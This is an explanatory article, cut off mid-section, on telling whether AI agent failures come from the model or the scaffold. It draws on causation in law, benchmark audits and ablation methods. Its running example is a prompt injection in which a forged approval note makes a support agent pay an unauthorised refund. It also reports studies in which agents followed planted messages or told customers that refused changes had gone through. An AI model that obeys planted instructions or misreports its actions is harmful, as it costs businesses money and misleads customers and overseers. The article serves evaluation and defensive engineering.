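# Attributing AI agent failures to the model or to the scaffold

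## The parts of an AI agent and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, acting on files, websites or business records. Examples include Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software, and customer-service programs that can look up orders and pay refunds. The model is a trained network that receives text and returns text. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the model's input, runs the actions the model proposes, stores the results and controls when the agent stops. When an agent goes wrong, someone has to decide whether to change the model or the scaffold. The two often belong to different companies, since many firms that build agents rent their model from a firm that trains it.

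### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's coding agent. The same cycle can drive a support agent for an online shop. Suppose a customer writes to ask for a refund on a lamp.

The scaffold first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the definitions of the tools the model may request, and the conversation so far, including the customer's message. Each tool definition gives a name, a description and a list of arguments. In Codex, every message also has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The scaffold sends all this to the model, which returns either a final message for the customer or a request to use a tool, such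 as an order lookup with an order number.

The model's request for an action is only text. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that a proposal is not an executed action, because the scaffold still has to validate it, run the matching code and, where necessary, reject or repair it. The action that runs may differ from the one the model requested. In an example from Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a model proposes an edit to one occurrence of a function, but the scaffold changes several because it has only the old text and the new text to work from.

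After the tool runs, the scaffold appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool request. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the customer's message to the reply, so one turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Each pass lengthens the context, and a model can take in only so much text at once. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, therefore checks the length after every tool result and, above a threshold, replaces the history with something shorter. This is called compaction, and it matters for attribution because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model has access only to the part of the agent's state that the scaffold puts into the context, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). If compaction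 drops the shop's rule about late returns, that rule cannot affect the next proposal, however good the model is.

### Six interfaces

"The scaffold" covers a lot of code, and an attribution that stops there gives an engineer little to work with. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide it into six interfaces: observe, context, control, act, update and govern. Their notation makes the division exact. At step $t$ the environment gives off a raw signal $x_t$, such as a database reply. With $g$ for the goal and $\mu_t$ for the information that the scaffold has kept from earlier steps,

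$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the cleaned-up observation, $c_t$ the context and $y_t$ the model's output. The sign $\sim$ means that the output is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the context, which is one reason two runs of the same agent can differ. The executed action has its own symbol, $a_t$, because one output may lead to no action or to several.

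| Interface | What it does | Everyday components | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback into something the model can use | Formatting and trimming of tool results and error messages | Extracts the customer's words from the ticket |
| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory | System prompt, tool definitions, compaction | Puts the refund policy next to the ticket |
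| Control | Coordinates model calls, retries, delegation, requests for input and stopping | Retry rules, stopping rules | Ends the run after the reply |
| Act | Maps proposals to operations | Parser, tool code | Calls the payment system |
| Update | Saves memory and files | Stored notes, saved history | Keeps a note on the customer |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks | Permission settings, spending limits | Blocks refunds above a set sum |

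Everyday components such as tools and memory can belong to more than one row. A tool's argument format belongs to the act interface, but its description is text that the model reads, so a badly worded description is a fault of context. Memory involves both update, which writes a note, and context, which later selects the note or omits it. Guo and colleagues use nearly the same six parts and list retries under two of them. It is therefore safer to name the operation at fault ("the summary left out the policy") than the component ("memory").

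### The environment and the grader

The environment lies outside both the model and the scaffold. For the shop, it consists of the order database, the payment system and whatever customers write. In a test, it also includes the task and its grader, the code or person that scores the result. Zhang and colleagues keep the success criteria outside the scaffold for this reason. The word "harness" can confuse the two because engineers use it for both the scaffold and the software that administers a test. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) distinguishes an agent harness, which acts during the task, from an evaluation harness, which acts afterwards.

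A faulty task or grader can produce a failing score that looks like an agent's mistake, and such faults are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of them as broken, and software engineers marked 249. Some tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Others accepted incomplete repairs, so a faulty grader can also hide an agent's failure.

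An earlier audit is more useful for explaining failures. In February 2026, OpenAI examined problems that models often failed in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected working solutions. The problems it examined are not representative of the whole benchmark, but they are the kind a developer would have studied to find weaknesses in the model.

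Often several parts are at fault together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, reports that the model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the test and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Clearly the model had not been the main obstacle. But Anthropic gives no breakdown of the 53-point gain, so we can't tell how much came from fixing the test and how much from changing the scaffold.

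The machine an agent runs on also affects its score. Amazon Science reports that lifting the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, typically changed accuracy by 5 to 10%.

### Failing, crashing and doing harm

Even with a sound grader, "the agent failed" can mean that the agent did not accomplish the task, that the run ended abnormally, or that the agent did something it should not have done. Zhang and colleagues measure the first two separately. They count a run as validly complete if it ends normally and leaves a result that the grader can read, whether right or wrong. A run can time out after most of the work is done and still earn credit for that work. In their tests, one pairing of model and scaffold completed every run validly but scored about 12 out of 100.

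Harm is harder to see in the scores because it can accompany success. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, and checked each agent's actions and statements to the customer against the company's policy and the data the agent had retrieved. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged the cases, though the researchers also reviewed 131 by hand.

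Not every violation causes harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect score, and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. One common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which probably hurt nobody.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, counted violations and correct work separately. They ran 19 current models through the same agent program on 41 office tasks, three times each, and blocked and recorded every attempted change to the data. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, such as telling a customer that a refused change had gone through. GPT-6 Astra and Nova Pro were among the four models with the lowest violation rates, at 22 to 24% of runs, but Astra did the task correctly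 in 88 of its 123 runs and Nova Pro in 30. An agent may commit few violations because it does little of the work, and a change that fixes one kind of failure can leave others unfixed.

### A refund that should not have happened

The customer with the lamp ordered it four months ago, and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. Staff can approve exceptions, which they enter in the order record, but this record has no such entry. The customer's message includes a paragraph laid out like a note from the billing department, saying that an exception is approved and that the full $180 should be issued now. The agent looks up the order and issues the refund by calling the refund tool. It then writes a polite confirmation and closes the ticket.

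This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that the agent reads and the model follows it as though it were an instruction. The run ended normally, and a grader that checked only for a closed ticket and a processed refund would have passed it. Anthropic's sketch of a refund evaluation includes both checks, but it also checks that the amount in the tool call is at most $100, which would have caught the failure.

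The payment is wrong because the approval entry is missing, and the same request would be proper if staff had approved it. *TACT-Bench* (2026) builds its refund tests on this distinction. In one legitimate case, the agent should issue a $75 store credit because a matching approval is on file. In the adversarial case, someone seeks an alternative payout without the required approval. Sadon and colleagues use a similar pair of tests, in which a customer claims in a ticket comment that the company has approved a 20% credit. The staff's own record contradicts the claim in one version and confirms it in the other. Making the agent refuse every such request would not fix the problem, because it would then fail the second version.

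Several things could have differed in the shop's run, and any of them might have prevented the payment:

- A different model might have treated the paragraph as a claim to check. When Sadon and colleagues planted false Slack messages about a support ticket, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed them in all three of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none, inside the same agent program.
- The system prompt might have said that an approval counts only if it appears in the order record.
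- The refund tool might have looked for the approval itself. The model's proposal would have been just as bad, but it would have produced an error instead of a payment.
- If the conversation was long, compaction may have boiled the paragraph down to "refund approved" and lost the fact that the customer wrote it. A better summary would have kept the source.
- The loop might have stopped to ask a member of staff before any payment.

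### One run and many

Explaining why the agent paid this customer is different from explaining why it pays in, say, 8 of every 100 tickets like this one. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and recommends running several because outputs vary. An agent that handles a ticket correctly 75% of the time will get three out of three right only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). Small samples can also hide failures. A model that follows a planted message 30% of the time still has about a one in three chance of not following it in any of three runs ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$), so Opus 5.5's clean record on the Slack task is weaker evidence than it looks.

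An explanation of an agent's failure rate may not explain a particular failure, and vice versa. A new line in the system prompt might halve the rate of bad refunds, but nobody could say that it would have prevented this one, since an unchanged rerun might also have come out right. A one-off database timeout that cut off the order lookup could explain the single run but would have almost no bearing on the rate.

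### What a transcript leaves open

A transcript records an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic relies on transcripts to tell an agent's real mistakes from valid solutions that a grader rejected, and a transcript of the refund would show whether the policy was in the context when the model proposed the payment. But a transcript records only what happened, so it can't show what would have happened under any of the five changes listed above.

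The readable record of an agent's run may also be incomplete. Bolin explains that in Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a summary with an encrypted block, and compaction produces another encrypted item. A company building on the service therefore holds parts of its own agent's history that it cannot read.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the model had become forgetful and repetitive. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced what looked like a worse model to three changes in the product around it: a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from the history on every turn once a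 session had been idle for an hour, and a system prompt line limiting the length of replies. The symptoms Laurenzo found were largely real, but the session files did not identify these causes. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden it from staff. It found the problem with the prompt line by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

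## Cause, repair and responsibility are separate questions

Someone who reads the transcript of the $180 refund and says "it was the model's fault" could mean any of three things:

- With a different model, the refund would not have gone out. This is a claim about cause.
- The model is the best thing to change if such refunds are to stop. This is a claim about repair.
- The provider, the company that trains and supplies the model, should answer for the lost money. This is a claim about responsibility.

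"It was the scaffold's fault" can be read in the same three ways, with the provider replaced by the integrator, the company that builds or configures the scaffold and offers the agent to others.

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré drew nearly the same distinction in *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that people use the idea of cause to predict what will happen under given conditions (which also tells them how to bring it about), to explain what has already happened, and to decide which outcomes someone is responsible for.

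Suppose the shop rents its support agent from a software firm, which rents the model from a provider. A stronger model might have ignored the customer's forged approval note, so the model may well be a cause of the failure. The scaffold is also a cause, because a $100 limit inside the refund tool would have stopped the payment with the same model. But the limit would be a mediocre repair, since it would let an $80 fraud through and hold up a $180 refund that staff had approved. A tool that checked for the approval entry would handle both correctly.

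Suppose the software firm had promised the shop that no refund above $100 would go out without a member of staff being involved. The firm would then be responsible for the missing limit, even if the approval check is the better repair. If the firm had promised nothing, but the provider had guaranteed that its model ignores instructions planted in customer messages, the provider would bear some responsibility. The run and the best repair are the same in both cases.

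Causing harm and being liable for it are separate questions in law too. Honoré points out that employers are liable for harm their employees do at work, without having caused it themselves. A person who does cause harm is liable only if the conduct was of a kind that the law treats as wrongful or as a source of liability, such as negligent driving.

Some tools treat cause and repair as one question. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes a system for improving scaffold and model together. One of its prompts gives a language model a failed trajectory and requires it to choose one "root cause" from a list of six. Five are scaffold faults, such as an ambiguous prompt, and the sixth is "agent_error". The answer must also name a part of the scaffold and propose a new value for one of its settings, so even a diagnosis of "agent_error" comes with a scaffold edit. This may be good engineering, since a scaffold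 can compensate for a model's mistakes, but a successful edit doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

### The but-for test and its alternatives

The usual legal test for cause is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of some harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying the test requires specifying what would have happened in place of the act. Michael Moore's *Causation in the Law*, the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of a defendant who negligently destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for want of one. The result of the test depends on whether, in the imagined alternative, the life preserver is intact or heavy seas destroyed it anyway. According to Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, the law settles this by comparing what happened with a specific alternative in which the defendant acted lawfully.

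An agent needs a replacement too, since it can't run without a model. Let $F(m, s)$ be the share of tickets like the lamp customer's on which model $m$ in scaffold $s$ pays wrongly, and let $m_0$ and $s_0$ be the present model and scaffold. The two claims about cause are then

$$F(m_1, s_0) < F(m_0, s_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(m_0, s_1) < F(m_0, s_0),$$

where $m_1$ is a named other model and $s_1$ a named other scaffold. These are rates because the model's output varies from run to run. Courts make a similar adjustment when nobody can prove what would have happened. As Moore describes it, they in effect consider whether the harm would have had the same chance of occurring without the act.

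Suppose the current agent makes a wrong payment on 8% of such tickets. Using a stronger model in the same scaffold lowers the rate to 1%, and keeping the current model but adding an approval check lowers it to zero. Then "a better model would have avoided it" and "a better scaffold would have prevented it" are both true. The two reductions, 7 and 8 percentage points, add up to nearly twice the original failure rate, so they can't be the model's and the scaffold's shares of the failures.

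It means little to say that a different model or a different scaffold would have prevented the failure unless the alternative is named. A perfect model would have avoided almost any failure, and a scaffold that blocked every payment would have prevented this one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 helped against the planted Slack messages, but the reverse swap would have made things worse. A $200 limit on the refund tool would not have stopped this payment, which was $180.

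Which alternative to name depends on the question. For repair, it should be something the team could install, with a cost and side effects it can accept. For responsibility, Schaffer's comparison with a defendant who acted lawfully carries over fairly well. Here the comparison is with the agent as the integrator promised it, or the model as the provider described it.

The choice of alternatives can also decide an automated verdict. *CausalFlow* (2026), by Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, applies a but-for test to single steps of a failed run. A language model proposes $K$ corrected versions of step $s_i$, and the system substitutes each one and re-executes everything after it. The step's score is

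$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{1 \le k \le K} \mathbb{I}\big[\text{the run succeeds with version } k \text{ of } s_i\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One success is enough for a score of 1, and a step scores 0 if none of the proposals happens to be the right correction. Luck matters as well. If later steps vary so much that even a useless correction ends in success 10% of the time, five useless corrections will produce at least one success 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$).

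Many published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading finished transcripts and labelling what went wrong, without comparing the run to any alternative. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such a label can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In their own work on ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack through responses from online services. The share among successful attacks was almost the same, at 84.9%, so it doesn't by itself show a weakness in how agents handle such responses. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear effect in either direction.

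### Picking out "the" cause

It is odd that people still ask whether the model or the scaffold was *the* cause when both pass the but-for test. Philosophers call picking one condition among many "causal selection", and several have thought it of little interest. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody has a right to single one out. David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles.

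Courts have to be stricter, and Hart and Honoré tried to state the principles in their book *Causation in the Law*. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, reduces their account to three requirements. Something is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, it is a voluntary human act or something abnormal, and no later act or abnormal event intervened. The second requirement explains why people blame a fire on the arsonist and not on the oxygen, though what counts as abnormal depends on who is asking.

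Hart and Honoré illustrate the second requirement with a famine in India. A peasant may name the drought as the cause, while the World Food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. Providers and integrators can easily disagree in the same way. A software firm that has used one refund tool for a year and changed its model last week will tend to see the new model as the departure from normal. A provider whose model works behind approval checks at other firms will see the missing check as the departure. The two companies could agree on every value of $F(m, s)$ and still name different causes.

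The third requirement makes the customer's conduct relevant. Hart and Honoré argue that someone who deliberately exploits another person's carelessness usually displaces it as the cause, so the forger would be the cause of the refund, not the model or the scaffold. They make an exception for carelessness that creates a commonly exploited opportunity. Leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York, for example, remains a cause of its theft. Prompt injection is familiar enough that benchmark designers routinely test for it, so a refund tool with no approval check seems much like the unlocked car.

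*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) examines what purpose it serves to single out one cause among several. In one experiment it discusses, administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a receptionist's desk, but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later needs a pen and has none. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

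To check whether people were just expressing blame, Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery, where the design allows only the black wire to touch it. Agreement that the wire caused the short circuit was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black one, even though people don't blame wires. Philosophers showed the same pattern. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers also concludes from experimental psychology that abnormality and choice, the two main principles in Hart and Honoré, have good empirical support.

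Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation is that people imagine replacing the abnormal thing with something normal, and that this habit is useful because the abnormal thing is usually the better one to change. People use "the cause" for the part of the causal structure that should be changed to prevent an outcome, out of all the parts that could be. If they are right, calling something the "root cause" already implies a recommendation to change it, and a team can go from naming a cause to choosing a repair without noticing that it has judged what is normal.

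That judgement can mislead. Lipton objects that many causes are normal, such as sunlight warming a rock or pneumonia killing an elderly patient. If every model on the market followed forged approval notes, doing so would be normal for a model, but it would still be a cause of the refund.

### Degrees of responsibility

Could a number replace the choice? Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause $A$ for an outcome $B$ as

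$$\text{dr}(A, B) = \frac{1}{N + 1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before $B$ depended on $A$ in the but-for sense. Something that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive, so $N = 0$ and each winning voter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, which gives each voter 1/6.

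In the refund case, suppose the agent's memory also contains a mistaken note reading "refund approved", and the model would pay if it read either this note or the forged paragraph. The refund tool still has no approval check. Adding the check would have stopped the payment by itself, so its absence has degree 1. Removing only the paragraph or only the note would not have stopped the payment, but removing both would have, so each has degree 1/2. The degrees add up to 2, and like the reductions in the failure rate, they are not shares of a total.

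The measure uses only the smallest set of changes, so it can give components the same score even when one belongs to more of the responsible groups, which an engineer would want to know. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a case with three players in which players 1 and 3 together are responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three get 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

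Despite its name, the degree of responsibility belongs to the question of cause. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew or should have known. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. By the same reasoning, an integrator whose own tests had shown the model following forged notes would be more to blame than one with no reason to suspect it. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the degree of blame falls short of moral responsibility because it leaves out people's intentions and the other actions open to them. It also doesn't account for promises.

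### Why not just fix it?

An engineer with a queue of failing tickets may care only about which change stops the bad refunds, and may be content to discuss fault later or not at all.

This is right about causal selection. Hitchcock and Knobe themselves accept that prediction and rational deliberation don't require singling out an actual cause. A team that knew $F(m, s)$ for every model and scaffold it could afford would know enough to choose among them.

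But those values are causal knowledge, and a repair relies on them being right because it has to work in future runs. Trying a change and watching what happens is a weak substitute for that knowledge. At a failure rate of 8%, a change that does nothing will be followed by 20 tickets without a failure about 19% of the time ($0.92^{20}$).

A change may also have saved one run for a reason that won't come up again. Lipton discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. Without the speeding, the driver would have reached the intersection at a different time and missed the lorry, so the speeding passes the but-for test. But the speeding did not make a collision more likely, so driving slowly on the next trip would not help prevent one. Similarly, removing a needless tool call might have prevented a database timeout in one run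 without making the next run any safer.

Other repairs fail because they fit the incident too closely. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times a page. Either cutting the "ands" or changing the reviewer would have saved the paper, but only changing the reviewer is a good plan for papers in general. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore notes from the billing department is like cutting the "ands" if the model accepts anything laid out like an internal memo, since the next forger can pose as the warehouse. The instruction might work if the model was responding specifically to the word "billing". To find out which was the cause, the team can rerun the ticket with the heading changed, and then with the layout removed.

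Whether responsibility should follow repair depends on what liability is for, and running the agent again won't resolve that. Some legal economists, as Moore reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, whether or not they caused it. If the software firm could add an approval check in a day and the provider would have to retrain its model, the firm would pay. Others hold that liability law exists to make those who culpably cause harm compensate the people they harmed. On that view, the price of the repair doesn't settle who owes the shop $180.

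## Ablating prompts, tools, memory and control flow

Comparing $F(m_0, s_0)$ with $F(m_0, s_1)$ requires a second scaffold, and the easiest one to build is the present scaffold with only one component removed, replaced or neutralised. Running the same tasks on both scaffolds is called an ablation. For the shop's agent, the team might run 200 tickets that contain forged approval notes, once with a particular line in the system prompt and once without it.

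*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists what has to stay the same in an ablation: the model, the rest of the prompt, the tasks, the token budget, the scaffold version and the scoring. If several of these change together, the result can only be attributed to the combined change. Each version also needs several runs, because an unchanged agent's results vary from run to run.

It helps to check that the agent used the component. In Jarmak's benchmark, one task ran for 41 turns without any calls to the tool under test, so it provided no evidence about that tool. A team can drop such tasks, but it should set the rule for doing so before anyone sees the scores.

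| Component | What to change | What to hold fixed | What a changed failure rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Delete a line, reword it, or cut the prompt to a minimum | Tool definitions, output format and, with a placebo, length | The outcome depends on that instruction or its wording |
| Tool | Substitute a stub with a fixed answer, or a stricter version | The name, description and argument format given to the model | The tool's results or checks affect the outcome |
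| Memory | Supply the full history in place of a summary | The state of the files and records | The summary loses or distorts something the model needs |
| Control flow | Make one model call in place of a loop, or switch off one rule | The information available and, where possible, the number of calls | Repeating, checking or stopping affects the outcome |

### System prompts and placebos

If the shop's system prompt is three pages long, a quick first test is to cut it to the refund policy and the tool instructions. If wrong payments then fall from 8% to 2%, something in the deleted text contributes to them, perhaps an instruction to settle every ticket in one reply. Restoring the text a few lines at a time will narrow down the cause.

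Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. To separate these effects from the effect of the instruction, the team replaces the line with a placebo of the same length that has nothing to do with refunds, such as the shop's opening hours. If wrong payments fall with the placebo too, the instruction was encouraging them. If they fall only when the line is deleted, length or position is the more likely explanation.

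The same control works for conversation histories. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment with repeated social dilemmas in which researchers replaced an agent's record of earlier rounds with an equally long, invented record of cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and the length of the record can't explain that increase.

Paraphrases test whether the exact wording matters. Jarmak cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning produced a median spread of 7.5 points in accuracy. If three rewordings of the line about single replies change the failure rate as much as deleting it does, the deletion is weak evidence about the effect of the instruction itself.

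### Stubs and stricter tools

A stub has the same name, description and argument format as the real tool but returns a fixed answer. If the shop's order lookup sometimes times out, replacing it with a stub that always returns the correct order record shows how many failures would remain if lookups never failed.

A stricter tool performs the real action but adds a check, like the refund tool that looks for an approval entry. The team should count refund requests and payments separately. If payments fall to zero while the model still requests the refund on 8% of tickets, the scaffold is blocking the model's error, and the model could still make a wrong payment through another tool that lacks the check.

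An ablation can also miss a component's effect if it measures only task completion. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent with a layer that must approve its code before the code runs. Removing the layer didn't change the task completion rate, but the agent followed policy less often.

### Compaction and the source of a claim

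For memory, the most direct comparison is between the history and its summary at the same point in the same run. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday applications. The agent used the model MiniMax-M3 and a compaction procedure adapted from OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

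Researchers recreated the state of the applications at each of 590 points where the scaffold compacted the history, then let the agent continue for up to five actions. Some continuations got the recent history word for word, and others got the new summary. With the summary, the agent made 0.108 more blocked or failed actions per continuation at the first step, or about one extra in every nine continuations.

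Missing facts are probably only part of the reason, because the agent could look most of them up again. Min and colleagues think that summaries make it harder for the model to tell where it is in the task. In a separate test at the end of runs, with a context budget of about 2,000 tokens, the model stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had the summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had the history with the oldest messages cut off.

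The effect on whole tasks was large and differed between models. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks solved, averaged over two runs. The middle column gives results with OpenClaw's instructions for writing the summary, and the last column gives results with instructions that Min and colleagues improved by automatic search.

| Model | No compaction | OpenClaw's instructions | Improved instructions |
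|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7 | 46.1 | 84.5 |

Without compaction, the two models are 3 points apart. Kimi looks much weaker if you see only the middle column, but rewriting the summary instructions was enough to bring it back to its uncompacted level.

These whole-task tests used a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which forces far more compaction than an agent with a larger window would need. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Min and colleagues recreated each state by replaying the recorded actions, but did not measure whether the result matched the original. Both versions went through the same procedure, so any mismatch seems more likely to have added noise than to have favoured the full history.

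An average can also hide a few very bad summaries. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), which also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, found that compaction commonly adds a mild burden, but severe damage is concentrated at a few points. A team investigating one failed run therefore needs to test the summary in that run.

Summaries can also omit who said something, as when the lamp customer's forged note becomes "refund approved". In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how a claim's apparent source affects whether a model rejects it. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to audit its work. In other versions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. With the most effective source label, models explicitly rejected the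 claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often in ten of twelve model-task combinations. The other two showed no significant rise.

Repeating the claim could have drawn attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. That added only 6.7 points. Putting the copy in tags had a larger effect. With Qwen2.5-72B, the rejection rate was 16.7% with no copy, 40% with a copy in meaningless tags and 70% with a copy in a memory entry. So part of the gain came from the tags and part from the memory label.

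The change was more in what the models said about the error than in their answers. They often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and final accuracy did not change significantly, though 30 tasks per combination may be too few to detect a moderate change. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the reasoning models already caught most of the errors without help.

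The method would suit the refund agent well. The shop could present the forged paragraph, word for word, as a customer message, a tool result and a saved note, and compare how often the agent pays. It should keep the system prompt fixed, because its wording can affect the result. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence telling Qwen2.5-72B to treat its memory as true, the model adopted a false claim from memory 70% of the time, up from 3.3%.

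Notes that an agent saves between tasks need one more comparison. Jarmak recommends testing the agent with its distilled notes, with no notes, and with the raw trajectory from the earlier task. If the raw trajectory works as well as the notes, the past experience is useful but distilling it adds nothing.

### Loops and stopping rules

To test a loop, the team can replace it with a single pass. For refunds, a script would look up the order and add the record to the context, and the model would decide in one call. If the single pass refuses forged notes that the looping agent accepts, the failure probably comes from something that builds up over the steps, such as the history.

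If the loop does better, it may be only because it gets more attempts. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed at least once in two independent attempts 84% of the time ($1 - 0.4^2$). Jarmak therefore recommends comparing any elaborate scaffold with a plain model call and with a plain call plus one retry. The retry must respond to something the deployed agent could detect, such as an error message. A retry that depends on the hidden grader gives the plain agent help it would never have in use.

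A team can also switch off one rule and leave the loop running. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), which tests agents in simulated homes, removing the rule that breaks deadlocks lowered the success rate by 11.8 points in one simulator and 17.6 in another. Removing memory hurt most on tasks that depended on earlier observations, where success in one simulator fell from 34.4% to 17.8%.

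These effects can vary with the model. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) froze the scaffolds built for several models and removed the part that controls execution. That part generally helped, but how much depended on the model. Keeping memory and context management seemed to help two models slightly and hurt a third, but the data were compatible with no effect on any of them.

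### When deletion breaks something else

Components depend on one another, so deleting one may make the agent fail merely because another still relies on it. If the shop removes the order lookup but leaves the instruction "always look up the order first", the model may keep requesting a tool that no longer exists. The failure rate would then include the effect of the leftover instruction as well as that of the missing lookup.

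One remedy is to fix whatever refers to the deleted part. *LocalLSTC* (2026) does this with an agent that operates graphical interfaces. One of the agent's components makes the model list candidate actions before choosing one. The version without this component also drops the list, the field for the best candidate and the explanation of the choice from the required response format.

Another remedy is to replace the removed component with something neutral, though neutral replacements are hard to find. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) kept its agent's memory and its map of the workflow but replaced the specialised procedure for updating them with a generic one. The average score fell from 83.09 to 73.38. It fell only to 77.34 with memory switched off altogether, and to 79.50 with the map switched off. The generic procedure may have filled both with poor material, in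 which case the replacement itself caused some of the drop of nearly 10 points.

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) change which model runs each module instead of removing modules, so the agent always has all its parts. The agent has four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection), each run by default by a small model, Llama 3 8B. They substitute the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules. Each result is relative to Llama 3 8B and would change with a different default.

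Some components are too interdependent to ablate individually. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, ablated only the scaffold components they could disable independently, because removing the others would have disrupted the agent's basic operation.

### Sharing credit between two fixes

Suppose the shop's team has a prompt fix and a tool fix, and tests all four combinations on a set of especially difficult tickets. The agent fails on 40% of them with neither fix, 20% with the prompt fix alone, 30% with the tool fix alone and 5% with both.

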